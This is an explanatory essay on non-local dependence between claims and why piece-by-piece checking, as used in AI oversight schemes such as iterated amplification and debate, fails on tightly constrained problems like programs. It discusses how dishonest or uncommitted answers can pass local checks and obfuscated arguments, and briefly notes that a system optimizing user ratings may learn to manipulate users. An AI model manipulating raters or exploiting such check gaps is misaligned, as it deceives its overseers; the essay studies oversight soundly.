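# Non-local dependence between claims: why tightly constrained problems such as programming are hard to check piece by piece

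## What does it mean for claims to depend on each other non-locally?

Claims depend on each other non-locally when nobody can tell whether one claim in an argument is acceptable without looking at others far away from it. A claim here is any statement small enough for someone to judge true or false, such as a line in a budget, a step in a proof, or a remark about what one function in a program returns. Many methods for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) rely on judging claims one at a time. These methods become unreliable when claims restrict one another so tightly that each looks right by itself while the whole is wrong, which is common in computer programs.

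"Non-local dependence" and "strongly constrained problem" are not established terms, and researchers who work on AI oversight mostly describe the difficulty in other terms. Here, a strongly constrained problem is one whose parts restrict each other so much that few combinations of individually reasonable parts work together. A local check is a judgement of one claim, or a few, by someone who does not see the rest.

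### Work that nobody can read in full

Software companies are already under pressure to check less than everything. In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the shared program. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person at Meta grew by 105.9 percent in lines of code over a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent. Together, these increases mean that each developer produces about three times as much code as before. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

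*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at another large software company and found similar pressure on reviewers. Of those who answered the question, 71 percent said their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less trouble keeping up. These are self-reports from one firm, but they are consistent with Meta's logs.

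The same problem comes up when developers train an AI system, because training rewards the outputs that people judge to be good. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how people with limited skill and time can give accurate feedback on work they could not fully check themselves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a system to do what people want depends on solving this problem. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Developers who cannot judge such work directly tend to reward something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimizes that measure strongly enough may learn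 to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### Splitting the question

The usual solution is decomposition, splitting a task or claim into smaller ones whose answers together settle it. If every piece is small enough for a person to judge, perhaps nobody needs to understand the whole.

Christiano and his co-authors proposed a version called iterated amplification. A person facing a hard question breaks it into subquestions, hands each to a copy of an AI assistant, and works out an answer from the replies. The developers then train the assistant to produce in one go the answer that the whole team produced. The improved assistant joins the next team, which can manage slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. To compare two designs for a public transit system, the person might ask one copy which design serves passengers better, another which costs less, and a third what could go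 wrong with each. Every one of those questions splits further. (How many people travel now? What did comparable lines cost to build?)

The method worked on all five puzzles that Christiano and colleagues tried, including finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The assistant learned almost as fast as it did from ordinary training on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems, and the researchers said their results gave no evidence on whether people can split interesting real tasks. They also acknowledged that solving the pieces of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole.

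Dependence between claims can affect correctness as well as efficiency. Suppose the copy that rates the usefulness of a transit design assumes a train every four minutes, and the copy that estimates its cost assumes a train every ten. Each answer may be reasonable on its own, but the person who combines them will recommend a system whose cost nobody has estimated. The procedure allows the person to fix the frequency first and write it into both questions, but they will only do so if they notice that both answers depend on it.

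Debate uses an opponent where amplification uses a team. In the game proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the recursive form, one debater supports an answer with subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the first debater supports that one with smaller subclaims. This continues until the dispute reaches something the judge can settle.

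Counting prime numbers is a clear example. Say Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 170. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, so Bob points to it and Alice has to split that half in turn. After about ten rounds, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and test that one number. A range of a million numbers would take only about twenty rounds, since each round halves what is left.

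Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine the same thing for software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI attacks it, claiming that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (a package of ready-made code). When the first cites the library's documentation, the second replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can look up the version quickly without understanding the change.

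Debate saves work by following a single path down the tree of subclaims. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the complete argument, spelled out in steps that a person can judge, may be too long even for the AI to produce. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a design that gives up this saving by having the judge evaluate the entire argument instead of focusing on a single disputed point. Some questions would then take an extreme amount of work to resolve, and others might be impossible to resolve.

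A debate that follows one path therefore relies on a small piece being informative about the whole. This holds in the prime-counting game because the total is the sum of the counts for the two halves. Irving and colleagues thought that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but they left open whether it gives the right result otherwise. They also worried about a judge who can take in only three neighbouring statements at a time in a debate of 100. Such a judge is still powerful in theory, but experiments are needed to find out whether real people can judge well when they see so little at once.

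### A majority and a timetable

Problems vary enormously in how much one can learn about the whole from a small piece. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether most published studies of a drug support its use. Suppose there are 300 studies and 200 are favourable. If critics overturned 49 of the favourable ones, the remaining 151 would still be a majority of the 300. A supervisor without time to read them all can read thirty picked at random, and more than nineteen times in twenty, most of those thirty will be favourable too. Small errors in the parts barely affect the conclusion, a property called stability.

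In a school timetable with 300 entries, one entry puts a chemistry class in laboratory 2 on Tuesday at ten. The room exists and has enough seats, and the teacher knows chemistry. Eleven pages later, another entry puts a biology class in the same room at the same time, and it also looks correct on its own. Nobody can find the fault by inspecting either entry alone, because each would be fine without the other. A supervisor who reads thirty entries at random and compares them all with each other catches the clash only if both entries are in the sample, which happens about one time in a hundred. Reading a tenth of the timetable therefore gives the supervisor almost no information about whether it works, whereas reading a tenth of the material on the drug gives a dependable answer.

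Sorting a timetable by room and hour puts two classes booked into the same room at the same time next to each other, so the clash is easy to see. But it also scatters each teacher's classes across the list, so a teacher booked in two places at once becomes harder to spot. Sorting by teacher instead separates the entries that clash over a room. Whether a dependency is local therefore depends on how the material is arranged, and with enough kinds of restriction, no single arrangement brings every pair of conflicting entries together.

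The two cases also call for different rules in a debate. Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent gave several arguments, because otherwise a short debate could not stand in for a large tree of arguments. This rule works for the timetable, which a single clash invalidates, but it works badly for the drug, since discrediting one study out of 200 shows very little. Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only if the other side has overstated it. They wanted experiments before anyone trusted such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

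### Joint constraint, fragility and correlated error

People use "the claims depend on each other" for at least three different situations, and the timetable already mixes two of them.

The first is joint constraint, where claims restrict each other's possible answers. If Ann had the family's only car all evening, then Ben did not drive home in it. In the timetable, suppose laboratories 2 and 3 are both open on Tuesday at ten. There are four ways to place the chemistry and biology classes, and two of them work because they put the classes in different rooms. Each class uses laboratory 2 in one of these plans and laboratory 3 in the other, so checking one class alone can't rule out either room, and the two placements have to be checked together.

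An argument is fragile if one false claim makes the whole argument fail. For example, the statement that none of a thousand bottles contains poison is false if a single bottle does. But the contents of one bottle don't restrict the contents of another, so checking them one at a time works, as long as somebody checks all of them or an opponent knows which one to open. Relying on an opponent fails for obfuscated arguments, which are known to contain a flaw that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. Checking a fragile argument requires a complete search, while checking jointly constrained claims requires looking at several of them together, and a supervisor may be able to do one but not the other.

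Correlated error concerns how mistakes arise rather than how claims bear on each other logically. Many claims fail from one shared cause, as when forty temperature readings are all two degrees high because the same faulty thermometer took them. This could now happen on a large scale in software. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers 2.8 million changes that AI agents submitted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and counts 208,145 that the same AI product both wrote and reviewed. Such cases were almost unknown in the first quarter of 2025. A reviewer with the author's blind spots may pass exactly the mistakes that the author tends to make. The count shows that this arrangement is common, but does not measure how often the errors coincide.

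Correlated errors can be better or worse than independent ones, so a supervisor who knows only that claims are "dependent" knows rather little about what to do. Suppose each of the thousand bottles has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contamination. The chance that every bottle is clean is only about 37 percent if the contaminations are independent, but 99.9 percent if contamination strikes the whole batch or none of it. In the drug studies, correlation makes matters worse. If each favourable study independently has a 5 percent chance of being worthless, the favourable studies practically never lose their majority. If all 200 relied on one laboratory test that has a 5 percent chance of being faulty, they lose it one time in twenty.

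The length or difficulty of an argument also doesn't determine whether its claims depend on each other non-locally. A survey of a hundred thousand households is a very long argument about average income, but it may have none of the three features if different teams did the interviews and a few bad forms don't affect the result. A single claim about how a protein folds may be too hard for every expert who looks at it, even if it doesn't depend on any other claim. However, these kinds of dependence are easier to miss in long and difficult arguments.

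People make local checks all the time, often with good reason. The benchmark in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), which scores AI code reviewers, leaves out any review comment that a reader could not have reached from the change alone. This is fair to the systems being tested, but a reviewer can score well without catching any fault that comes from how the change interacts with the rest of the program. At Meta, Adams and colleagues describe an automated system that has approved and merged more than 331,000 changes. Changes reviewed by this system are later reversed a third as often as other changes. The system takes on only changes that look low-risk, so the comparison is tilted in its favor, but most of its job is picking out the changes that are safe to judge this way. Checking a program, a proof or a plan involves the same problem of working out when local checks can stand in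 for a check of the whole.

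## How can every small part pass a check while the whole is impossible?

Making a school timetable is an example of what computer scientists call a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem has variables, a list of allowed values for each, and constraints, which are rules about which values may go together. In the timetable, each class is a variable, its values are the possible combinations of room and hour, and one constraint forbids putting chemistry and biology in the same laboratory at the same hour. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it is a solution if it breaks no constraint. Most constraints involve only two or three variables, so each is quick to test, and the difficulty comes from how they combine.

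### A ring of 101 people

In a ring of 101 people, each person must wear red or blue, and neighbours must wear different colours. The problem has 101 variables, each with two possible values, and 101 constraints, one for each pair of neighbours.

The people in this ring cannot all follow the rule. If person 1 wears red, person 2 has to wear blue, person 3 red, and so on, so everyone with an odd number wears red. That includes person 101, who stands next to person 1. Starting with blue leads to the same clash. The clash occurs because 101 is odd, but no single constraint depends on the number of people. If the organizer excuses any one pair from the rule, the colours can alternate from one member of that pair all the way round to the other. So any 100 of the constraints can be satisfied together, but all 101 cannot. Even a very good checker who looks at only 100 of them will find no mistake.

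Suppose Carol claims over the telephone that she has dressed the ring correctly, and a checker asks her about one pair of neighbours at a time. She can pass every check by making up her answers as she goes. She first says that person 7 wears red and person 8 wears blue, then, when asked about the next pair, that person 8 wears red and person 9 wears blue. Person 8 has changed colour, but each answer satisfies its own constraint, so a checker who considers the answers one at a time won't notice. Keeping statistics doesn't help either. If Carol tosses a coin each time to decide which neighbour wears red, each person is red in about half the answers, whichever neighbour the question includes. The averages agree even though there is no correct way to dress the ring.

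Now suppose Carol has to write down all 101 colours and seal the list before she hears any questions. At least one pair of neighbours must match, and if she is careful, only one will. A random check finds that pair with probability 1/101. If the checker never repeats a pair, 51 checks give a better than even chance of finding it, and 96 give a 95 percent chance.

Carol's improvised answers create a commitment problem. She has no fixed set of answers, so there is no particular wrong one to find, and more checks of the same kind don't help. Once she seals her answers in a list, only a search problem remains, because the list contains a wrong pair that somebody has to find. More checks make finding it more likely, and so does an opponent who knows where to look.

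The mathematician Ernst Specker told a parable that has the same structure with only three boxes. A seer lets each of his daughter's suitors open two of the boxes, and the suitor always finds a gem in one and nothing in the other. If the contents were fixed, this could not go on for long, because two of the three boxes must be alike and a suitor would eventually open those two. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) connects the parable to the ring by explaining that two agents who could coordinate their answers in the seer's way would convince a checker every time that two colours are enough for an odd ring.

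A checker can create some commitment by questioning two people separately, which is also the idea behind cross-examining a copy of an AI debater. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, analyse this as a game. Two players agree on any plan they like, but cannot talk once the questions begin. The referee sometimes asks both of them about the same person, and their answers must match. At other times the referee asks them about two neighbours, and their answers must differ. The questions about the same person are essential, because otherwise one player could always say red and the other always blue. With them, every plan fails on at least one of the 202 possible pairs of questions, so a random pair catches the players with a probability of at least 1/202. Separate questioning has turned the commitment problem into a search problem, but the search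 is still slow. (Quantum physics allows an odd exception. Players who share entangled particles can get the failure rate down to about one round in 16,500 without exchanging a word.)

A checker who records the answers and chooses the questions well can do much better on the ring. Persons 1 and 51 are fifty steps apart, so if the colours between them alternate properly, the two wear the same colour. If Carol says they differ, there is a mistake somewhere in those fifty steps, and if she says they match, there is one in the other fifty-one. The checker then asks about someone in the middle of the faulty stretch, works out which half must contain a mistake, and repeats. After at most eight answers, the checker has found two neighbours wearing the same colour. This works even if Carol improvises, because the checker holds her to her earlier answers. The prime-counting debate uses the same halving,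 which works here because any two people cut the ring into separate pieces.

### Contradictions with no almost-right answer

The ring has an assignment that is nearly right, but some systems have nothing close to a solution, even though every small part of them can be solved on its own.

The simplest examples use parity constraints, each of which fixes whether the sum of a few variables is even or odd. Cleve and colleagues describe an example in which a three-by-three grid must be filled with 0s and 1s so that every row has an even sum and every column an odd one. Adding up the rows gives an even total for the grid, but adding up the columns gives an odd total, so no grid works. Yet any five of the six constraints can be satisfied together.

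Suppose there are a million variables, each 0 or 1, and 36 million random parity constraints. Each constraint picks three variables, and a coin toss decides whether their sum must be even or odd. Guessing all the values will satisfy about half of the constraints. *Linear Level Lasserre Lower Bounds for Certain k-CSPs* (Schoenebeck, 2008) contains a proof that, for any margin δ, if a random system has at least (ln 2)/(2δ²) + 1 constraints per variable, then no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ½ + δ of them, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system grows. Thirty-six constraints per variable are enough for a margin of 0.1, so every assignment almost certainly violates at least 40 percent of the constraints.

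The proof is by counting. Any one assignment has less than one chance in 10<sup>312,000</sup> of satisfying more than 60 percent of the 36 million constraints. There are only about 10<sup>301,030</sup> assignments, so almost certainly none of them satisfies that many.

Yet every small part of such a system has a solution. Schoenebeck shows that for some fixed fraction β, every set of up to βn constraints in a system with n variables is free of contradiction, again with a probability that approaches 1. If a small set did contradict itself, we could remove every constraint that the contradiction doesn't need. Each remaining variable would then appear in at least two constraints, because a constraint with a variable to itself can always be satisfied by changing that variable. A contradictory set of 100 constraints has 300 places for variables, so it would involve at most 150 variables. Small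 sets of random constraints rarely share so many variables. Barak's *SOS Lecture 4* uses systems in which every small set involves at least 1.7 variables per constraint, more than the 1.5 that a contradiction allows.

The result is about very small parts of very large systems. Even with a thousand variables and 36,000 constraints, we should expect about two pairs of constraints that involve the same three variables and contradict each other.

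A checker could also derive new constraints from the existing ones instead of only testing small sets of them. Adding two parity constraints produces a third, in which any variable they share cancels out. Schoenebeck adapts an argument by Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson to show that this never reaches a contradiction if the checker keeps only constraints that involve at most a certain fixed fraction of the variables.

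Asking for probabilities doesn't expose the problem either. Somebody could state probabilities for the values of every group containing up to a fixed fraction of the variables. Each group's probabilities would respect every constraint inside the group, and any two groups would agree about the variables they share. This can happen even when no assignment satisfies much more than half of the constraints. Barak credits Grigoriev with first proving this in 2001 and Schoenebeck with rediscovering it in 2008.

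But once the answers are fixed, such a system is far easier to check than the ring. Since every assignment breaks at least 40 percent of the constraints, six random checks find a broken constraint more than 95 percent of the time, and they read at most eighteen of the million values. The ring needed 96 of its 101 checks for the same confidence. If the answers are instead made up separately for each check, even six million checks won't reveal the problem.

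A computer can easily find the contradiction by working on the whole system. Gaussian elimination, the school method of substituting one equation into another, determines whether a parity system has an exact solution, because the intermediate equations can grow as long as necessary. Barak calls the method "extremely brittle" because it is useless if even a small share of the constraints are wrong. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which some assignment satisfies 99.9 percent of the constraints from one in which no assignment satisfies more than 51 percent. An NP-hard problem has an efficient method only if a great many other problems that seem intractable have one too. OpenAI's 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture extends this kind of result. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof implies that, for many optimization problems, even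 slightly beating a standard approximation technique is NP-hard.

### When small checks are enough

Checking small pieces works well when the constraint graph has no loops. This graph has a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. A connected graph without loops is called a tree.

Suppose a journey uses three trains, each of which runs for an hour. The first can leave at 8, 10 or 12, the second at 9.30 or 11.30, and the third only at 11. A traveller can work backwards, comparing two trains at a time. The 11.30 arrives too late for the third train, so the traveller rules it out. The 10 and the 12 arrive too late for the 9.30, so the traveller rules them out too. The 8 o'clock remains, so the whole journey is possible, though the traveller never compared all three trains together. If no first train had remained, the journey would have been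 impossible. The method works whenever the constraints form a tree, of any size, by starting at the tips and working inwards.

On the ring of 101 people this method rules out nothing, because whichever colour a person wears, a neighbour can still wear the other. The method works again if the checker looks at three people at a time and always includes person 1. The checker looks at persons 1, 2 and 3, then at 1, 3 and 4, then at 1, 4 and 5, and so on, noting each time whether the newest person must match person 1. In the last group, person 101 must match person 1, which the rules forbid.

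Treewidth measures how large these groups have to be. We arrange the variables in overlapping groups and link the groups into a tree, so that every constraint fits inside some group and the groups containing any one variable form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group, minus one, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. A tree has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2. *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for problems with D possible values per variable, a standard method takes time proportional to D<sup>treewidth</sup>, multiplied by some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem with many variables can therefore be easy if its treewidth is small. With two colours and treewidth 2, the exponential factor is 4. At treewidth 20 it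 is about a million, and at treewidth 100 about 10<sup>30</sup>.

For a broad class of problems, Greilhuber and colleagues work out exactly how small the base of this exponential can be. Their lower bound depends on an unproved hypothesis about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore also a stronger assumption that earlier results of this kind relied on. The weaker hypothesis that Greilhuber and colleagues use had not been refuted as of November 2026.

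In the random parity systems, treewidth grows in proportion to the number of variables, so there is no arrangement into small groups. It also means that no small set of variables splits the system into separate pieces, so the halving trick that caught Carol fails there.

Local checks can still be reliable when treewidth is high. If every square on a chessboard must differ in colour from the squares beside it, the constraint graph has treewidth 8, but checking pairs is enough because the whole board folds onto a single pair of neighbouring squares. Any valid colouring of that pair can be repeated across the board. *Tree Projections and Structural Decomposition Methods* (2012) covers the general case, in which local checks are reliable if the smallest pattern the problem folds onto is narrow enough.

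Whether checking small parts is enough also depends on the kind of constraint. *Promise Constraint Satisfaction and Width* (2021) describes a result about problems built from one fixed set of constraint types. Either checking groups of variables of some constant size settles every such problem, however large, or it fails on some problems even when the groups grow with the problem, as long as they grow more slowly than the total number of variables. Constant-size groups are enough for colouring with two colours, but not for parity constraints. Where they are enough, a very simple procedure also works, according to *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026). The checker tries one value for one variable, follows the consequences from neighbour to neighbour, and discards the value if they lead to a contradiction. Where they are not enough, a supervisor who can take in ten claims at a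 time instead of five should not expect to do much better.

### Rewriting a solution so that one error shows everywhere

Random checks do badly on the ring because one bad pair can leave the other 100 constraints satisfied. A solution can be written in a form that avoids this problem. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem applies to any claim with a proof that a computer can check in reasonable time, such as the claim that a particular constraint problem has a solution. Such a proof can always be rewritten so that a checker can judge it by reading a fixed number of symbols at random, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, any purported proof fails with at least some fixed probability, and repeating the test makes the chance of missing the error as small as the checker likes.

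Polynomials give an idea of how this is possible. We can number the people in the ring from 1 to 101 and write 0 for red and 1 for blue. Exactly one polynomial of degree 100 or less passes through these 101 values, just as exactly one straight line passes through two points. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by the prime number 10,007, so every value is a whole number below 10,007. We then write down the polynomial's value at all 10,007 possible points instead of only these 101. Two different polynomials of degree 100 or less agree at no more than 100 points, so changing one person's colour changes at least 9,907 of the 10,007 entries.

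The rule that neighbours must differ can also be written as an equation between polynomials, using extra tables that the author of the proof supplies. If even one pair of neighbours breaks the rule, the equation fails at nearly every point, so testing it at one random point will probably reveal the fault.

A dishonest author might fill the tables with numbers that come from no such polynomial. Catching this takes more work, because any 101 entries fit some polynomial of degree 100 or less, so a checker would have to read at least 102 to notice anything wrong. Real constructions use polynomials in several variables, which can have a much lower degree, and then encode the result further. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) identifies testing whether a table comes from a low-degree polynomial as the main obstacle to getting the number of symbols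 the checker reads down to a constant. The proof uses fairly elementary algebra to overcome this, and the full instructions for the checker and for an honest author take about a page each.

Irit Dinur found another proof of the theorem, which *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026) describes as gap amplification. The proof transforms the constraints in rounds. Each round makes the system larger and about doubles the share of constraints that even the best assignment breaks, until that share reaches a fixed level. A problem like the ring, where the best assignment breaks one constraint in 101, becomes more like a random parity system, where a few random checks are enough.

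The rewritten proof need not be very long. *Polynomial Swap Coboundary Expansion with Applications to LTCs and PCPs* (2026) gives a version in which the checker reads only two symbols. For a problem of size n, the proof's length is at most n times a power of log n, but that power rises very steeply as the acceptable chance of error falls.

The demands on people are harder to reduce. The author needs a complete solution before encoding it, since each entry in the table depends on all 101 colours. The author must also fix every entry before the checker chooses which ones to read, because somebody who invented entries on request could make those few fit together, as Carol did. The PCP theorem therefore helps with the search problem but not the commitment problem. It also applies only where the rules are precise enough for a computer to test, which excludes a claim such as "this transit plan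 serves passengers well".

A person also can't tell from an entry such as 6,213 in the table who is wearing what, and a failed check shows that something is wrong but not which two neighbours clash. As with the sorted timetable, how local an error is depends partly on how somebody writes the solution down. The same mistake is easy to miss in the plain list of colours, where one bad pair sits among a hundred good ones, but is visible almost anywhere in the table of 10,007 numbers. However, only the list would help someone find the two neighbours and change what they are wearing.

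## Why does programming resist being split into separately checked parts?

Two functions can each match their own description and still fail when a program uses them together. Suppose a program keeps a list of numbers. One function, *add*, puts a new number at the end of the list. Another, *find*, looks for a number by binary search. It compares the number with the one in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats this on the remaining half. Binary search only works if the list is in order.

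The list starts as [2, 5, 9]. A user adds 4, which makes it [2, 5, 9, 4], and then searches for 4. The list now has two middle numbers, and *find* takes the earlier one, 5. Since 4 is smaller than 5, *find* discards the 5 and everything after it, including the 4 at the end. Only the 2 is left. Since 4 is larger than 2, it would have to come after the 2, but nothing remains there, so *find* reports that the list does not contain 4.

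A reviewer who reads only *add* will approve it, because it puts the new number at the end of the list, as the description requires. Another reviewer who tries *find* on [2, 4, 5, 9] will get the right answer for every number and approve that too. The fault is in the unwritten assumption that the list stays in order.

It is also unclear which function is wrong. A programmer could change *add* so that it puts each number in its proper place, change *find* so that it looks at every number, or sort the list before each search. Each repair would work, but each implies that the mistake was in a different place. If *find* came with a contract, a statement of what it requires and guarantees, the blame would fall on whoever used it on an unsorted list. But a reviewer who saw only *add* would still have no reason to object.

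Running the program may not reveal the fault either. If the user adds 12 instead of 4, the list is [2, 5, 9, 12], which is in order, so a tester who adds numbers in rising order will notice nothing. The fault can also make *find* miss numbers that were in the list from the start. If the user adds 4 and then 1, 3 and 6, the list becomes [2, 5, 9, 4, 1, 3, 6], and *find* can no longer locate the 9.

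A program with 20 functions has 190 pairs of functions that might clash like this, and one with 40 has 780. In most pairs, the two functions have nothing to do with each other. Jackson (2026), in *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, gives the example of Monzo, a British bank that runs more than 1,500 separate software services with 9,300 dependencies between them. That many services form over a million pairs, so fewer than one pair in a hundred has a direct dependency. A reviewer who knew which pairs mattered would have far less to check. But a record of which functions call which is not enough to identify them, because *add* and *find* never call each other and are connected only through the list.

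### What ties pieces of code together

The list is an example of shared state, data that several functions read or change. In a restaurant booking system that Jackson describes, taking a reservation creates a record and marks the time slot as unavailable. Suppose somebody then writes a cancellation function that deletes the record but leaves the slot marked as unavailable. The reservation is cancelled, but nobody else can book the table, so it stays empty all evening.

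"The list is in order" and "every taken slot has a reservation" are invariants, rules that must hold for the data whenever another part of the program uses it. Twenty functions may preserve an invariant for years until somebody writes a twenty-first that breaks it. That programmer has to know the rule but may have no reason to open the file that explains it.

Functions also have to use the same form for the data they exchange. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes one programmer storing records as a list while another writes code that looks them up in a dictionary, a structure that finds each record by a label such as a customer number. Each piece of code works on its own, but they fail when combined. In languages with strict types, a compiler (the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) catches many such mismatches. But it usually accepts a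 wrong unit, because lengths in metres and feet are both just numbers. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds to another that required newton-seconds, which made the figures wrong by a factor of about 4.45.

Order and timing can cause faults that checking functions in pairs would not find. Suppose one function locks the customer file and then waits for the order file. Another locks the order file and waits for the stock file, and a third locks the stock file and waits for the customer file. Any two can run together, because one can always get both its files, finish, and release what the other needs. But if all three run at once, each can lock its first file and then wait forever for its second. A program with twenty functions has 1,140 groups of three to check for such faults.

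Some coupling comes from outside the program. Suppose two programmers test their code against different versions of the same library, and the older version returns dates as text while the newer one returns them as numbers. Both programmers' tests pass, but the finished program can usually load only one version, so part of it will break.

Programmers make many decisions that they never write down. One programmer takes the end date of a hotel booking to mean the last night of the stay, and another takes it to mean the morning of departure. Both readings are sensible, and neither programmer is likely to mention theirs, because it doesn't feel like a decision. The hotel then bills some guests for an extra night.

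### Can good design make code local?

Software designers have long known about these problems, and they say good design keeps most of them small. If they are right, a supervisor who can't check a program piece by piece should send it back and ask for a better-designed one.

The political scientist Herbert Simon gave a general reason for optimism in 1962, when he argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts within a subsystem interact strongly while the subsystems interact only weakly. One of his examples is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, whereas the rooms affect each other slowly. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next hour, we can ignore the other rooms. Over a longer period, we need only their average temperatures.

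This argument relies on weak connections having small effects. They do when heat passes through a wall, but not always in software. Two parts of a banking program might exchange a single value once a year, and if that value is wrong, every customer's interest could be wrong.

In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas proposed dividing a program into separate units, called modules, so that each hides a design decision that might change. Other modules use it only through an interface, a fixed set of operations with known results. Under this principle, *add* and *find* belong in the same module, which hides the order of the list. The rest of the program relies only on *find* locating whatever *add* has stored. A programmer could still write the bug, but a reviewer can catch it by reading this one module, because it contains both of the functions that clash.

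Information hiding, as Parnas called this, assumes that designers can tell in advance which decisions to hide and that the interface covers everything other programmers come to rely on. Suppose the module also prints the list, and for years the numbers come out in rising order. Somebody may write a report that depends on this order even though nobody promised it. A later programmer can then break the report by changing how the module stores its numbers, which the design is supposed to allow.

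Jackson says ordinary programs depart from this ideal because programmers may put several purposes into one module, or spread one purpose over several modules that must then coordinate. He recommends building each module around one familiar purpose, such as reserving or notifying, and moving all the coordination into separate rules. When he tried this with a language model, it wrote the modules for logging in, posting, favouriting and tagging in one attempt, but needed repeated attempts to write the coordination rules. Jackson attributes this difference to the modules being generic and the rules being specific to each application. His trial had no comparison group, but it suggests that a good design concentrates the difficulty in fewer places instead of removing it.

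The frame rule of separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed around 2000, states precisely when local reasoning about code is safe. Its notation {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the code C runs, then Q is true afterwards. The rule allows us to conclude from this that

{P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

The star means that the two statements on either side of it describe separate areas of memory. If R is true before C runs, and C doesn't touch the memory that R describes or change any variables that R mentions, then R is still true afterwards. For example, let C be the code that adds 4 to the list. Let P be the statement that the list is [2, 5, 9], Q that it is [2, 5, 9, 4], and R that a customer's name, stored elsewhere, is Ann. We can check C without knowing about the customer's name, which will still be Ann after C runs.

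However, we can't choose "the list is in order" as R, because it describes memory that C changes. The frame rule saves the reviewer from considering everything a piece of code leaves alone, which is nearly everything in a large program. But someone still has to state the invariant for data that two pieces of code share, and check that both respect it. The rule also assumes we know which memory the code touches, and it covers only what the logic describes. Two functions with separate memory can still slow each other down or overwrite the same file on disk.

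In the constraint graphs described earlier, good design arranges a program into small groups with few lines between them. Some of the most useful evidence on how well this works in practice comes from experiments in which several people or AI agents write parts of the same program. Someone who writes one part without seeing the rest has to guess what the other parts rely on, much as someone checking that part alone would.

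### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a project to test whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". Ought, a research organization, was interested in this because iterated amplification depends on it. In one experiment, from September to November 2018, programmers worked in a relay. Each had ten minutes with a problem before passing the code and a page of notes to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and would have taken one player working alone between 20 and 90 minutes.

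The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem attempted, which would often be enough for one person to solve it. The organizers concluded that the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but they had no solo programmers for comparison. They also spread the players across many problems, so 15 problems never had more than five people working on them, and players might have improved with practice.

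The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem without solving it. A single wrong line, which recorded the first digit of a number incorrectly, was still there when the last player finished. To find a bug like that, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was sometimes only enough to read the notes. One participant felt most useful when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which requires no knowledge of the wider problem.

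### Two agents and one program

Chacón Sartori ran an experiment that closely resembles the problem of the sorted list. Each of the 51 tasks was to write a class, which bundles data with the functions that work on it. Two copies of the same AI model each wrote half of the functions. He told one to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, and he removed the lines of code that set up the shared data.

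The agents' combined code passed 58 percent of the tests on average when they had full descriptions that named the data structures, and 25 percent when they had only the names and inputs of the functions. A single agent that wrote the whole class, and could see the set-up lines, scored 89 and 56 percent with the same two kinds of description. Fuller descriptions helped a great deal, but the combined code scored about thirty points lower than the single agent's code in both cases.

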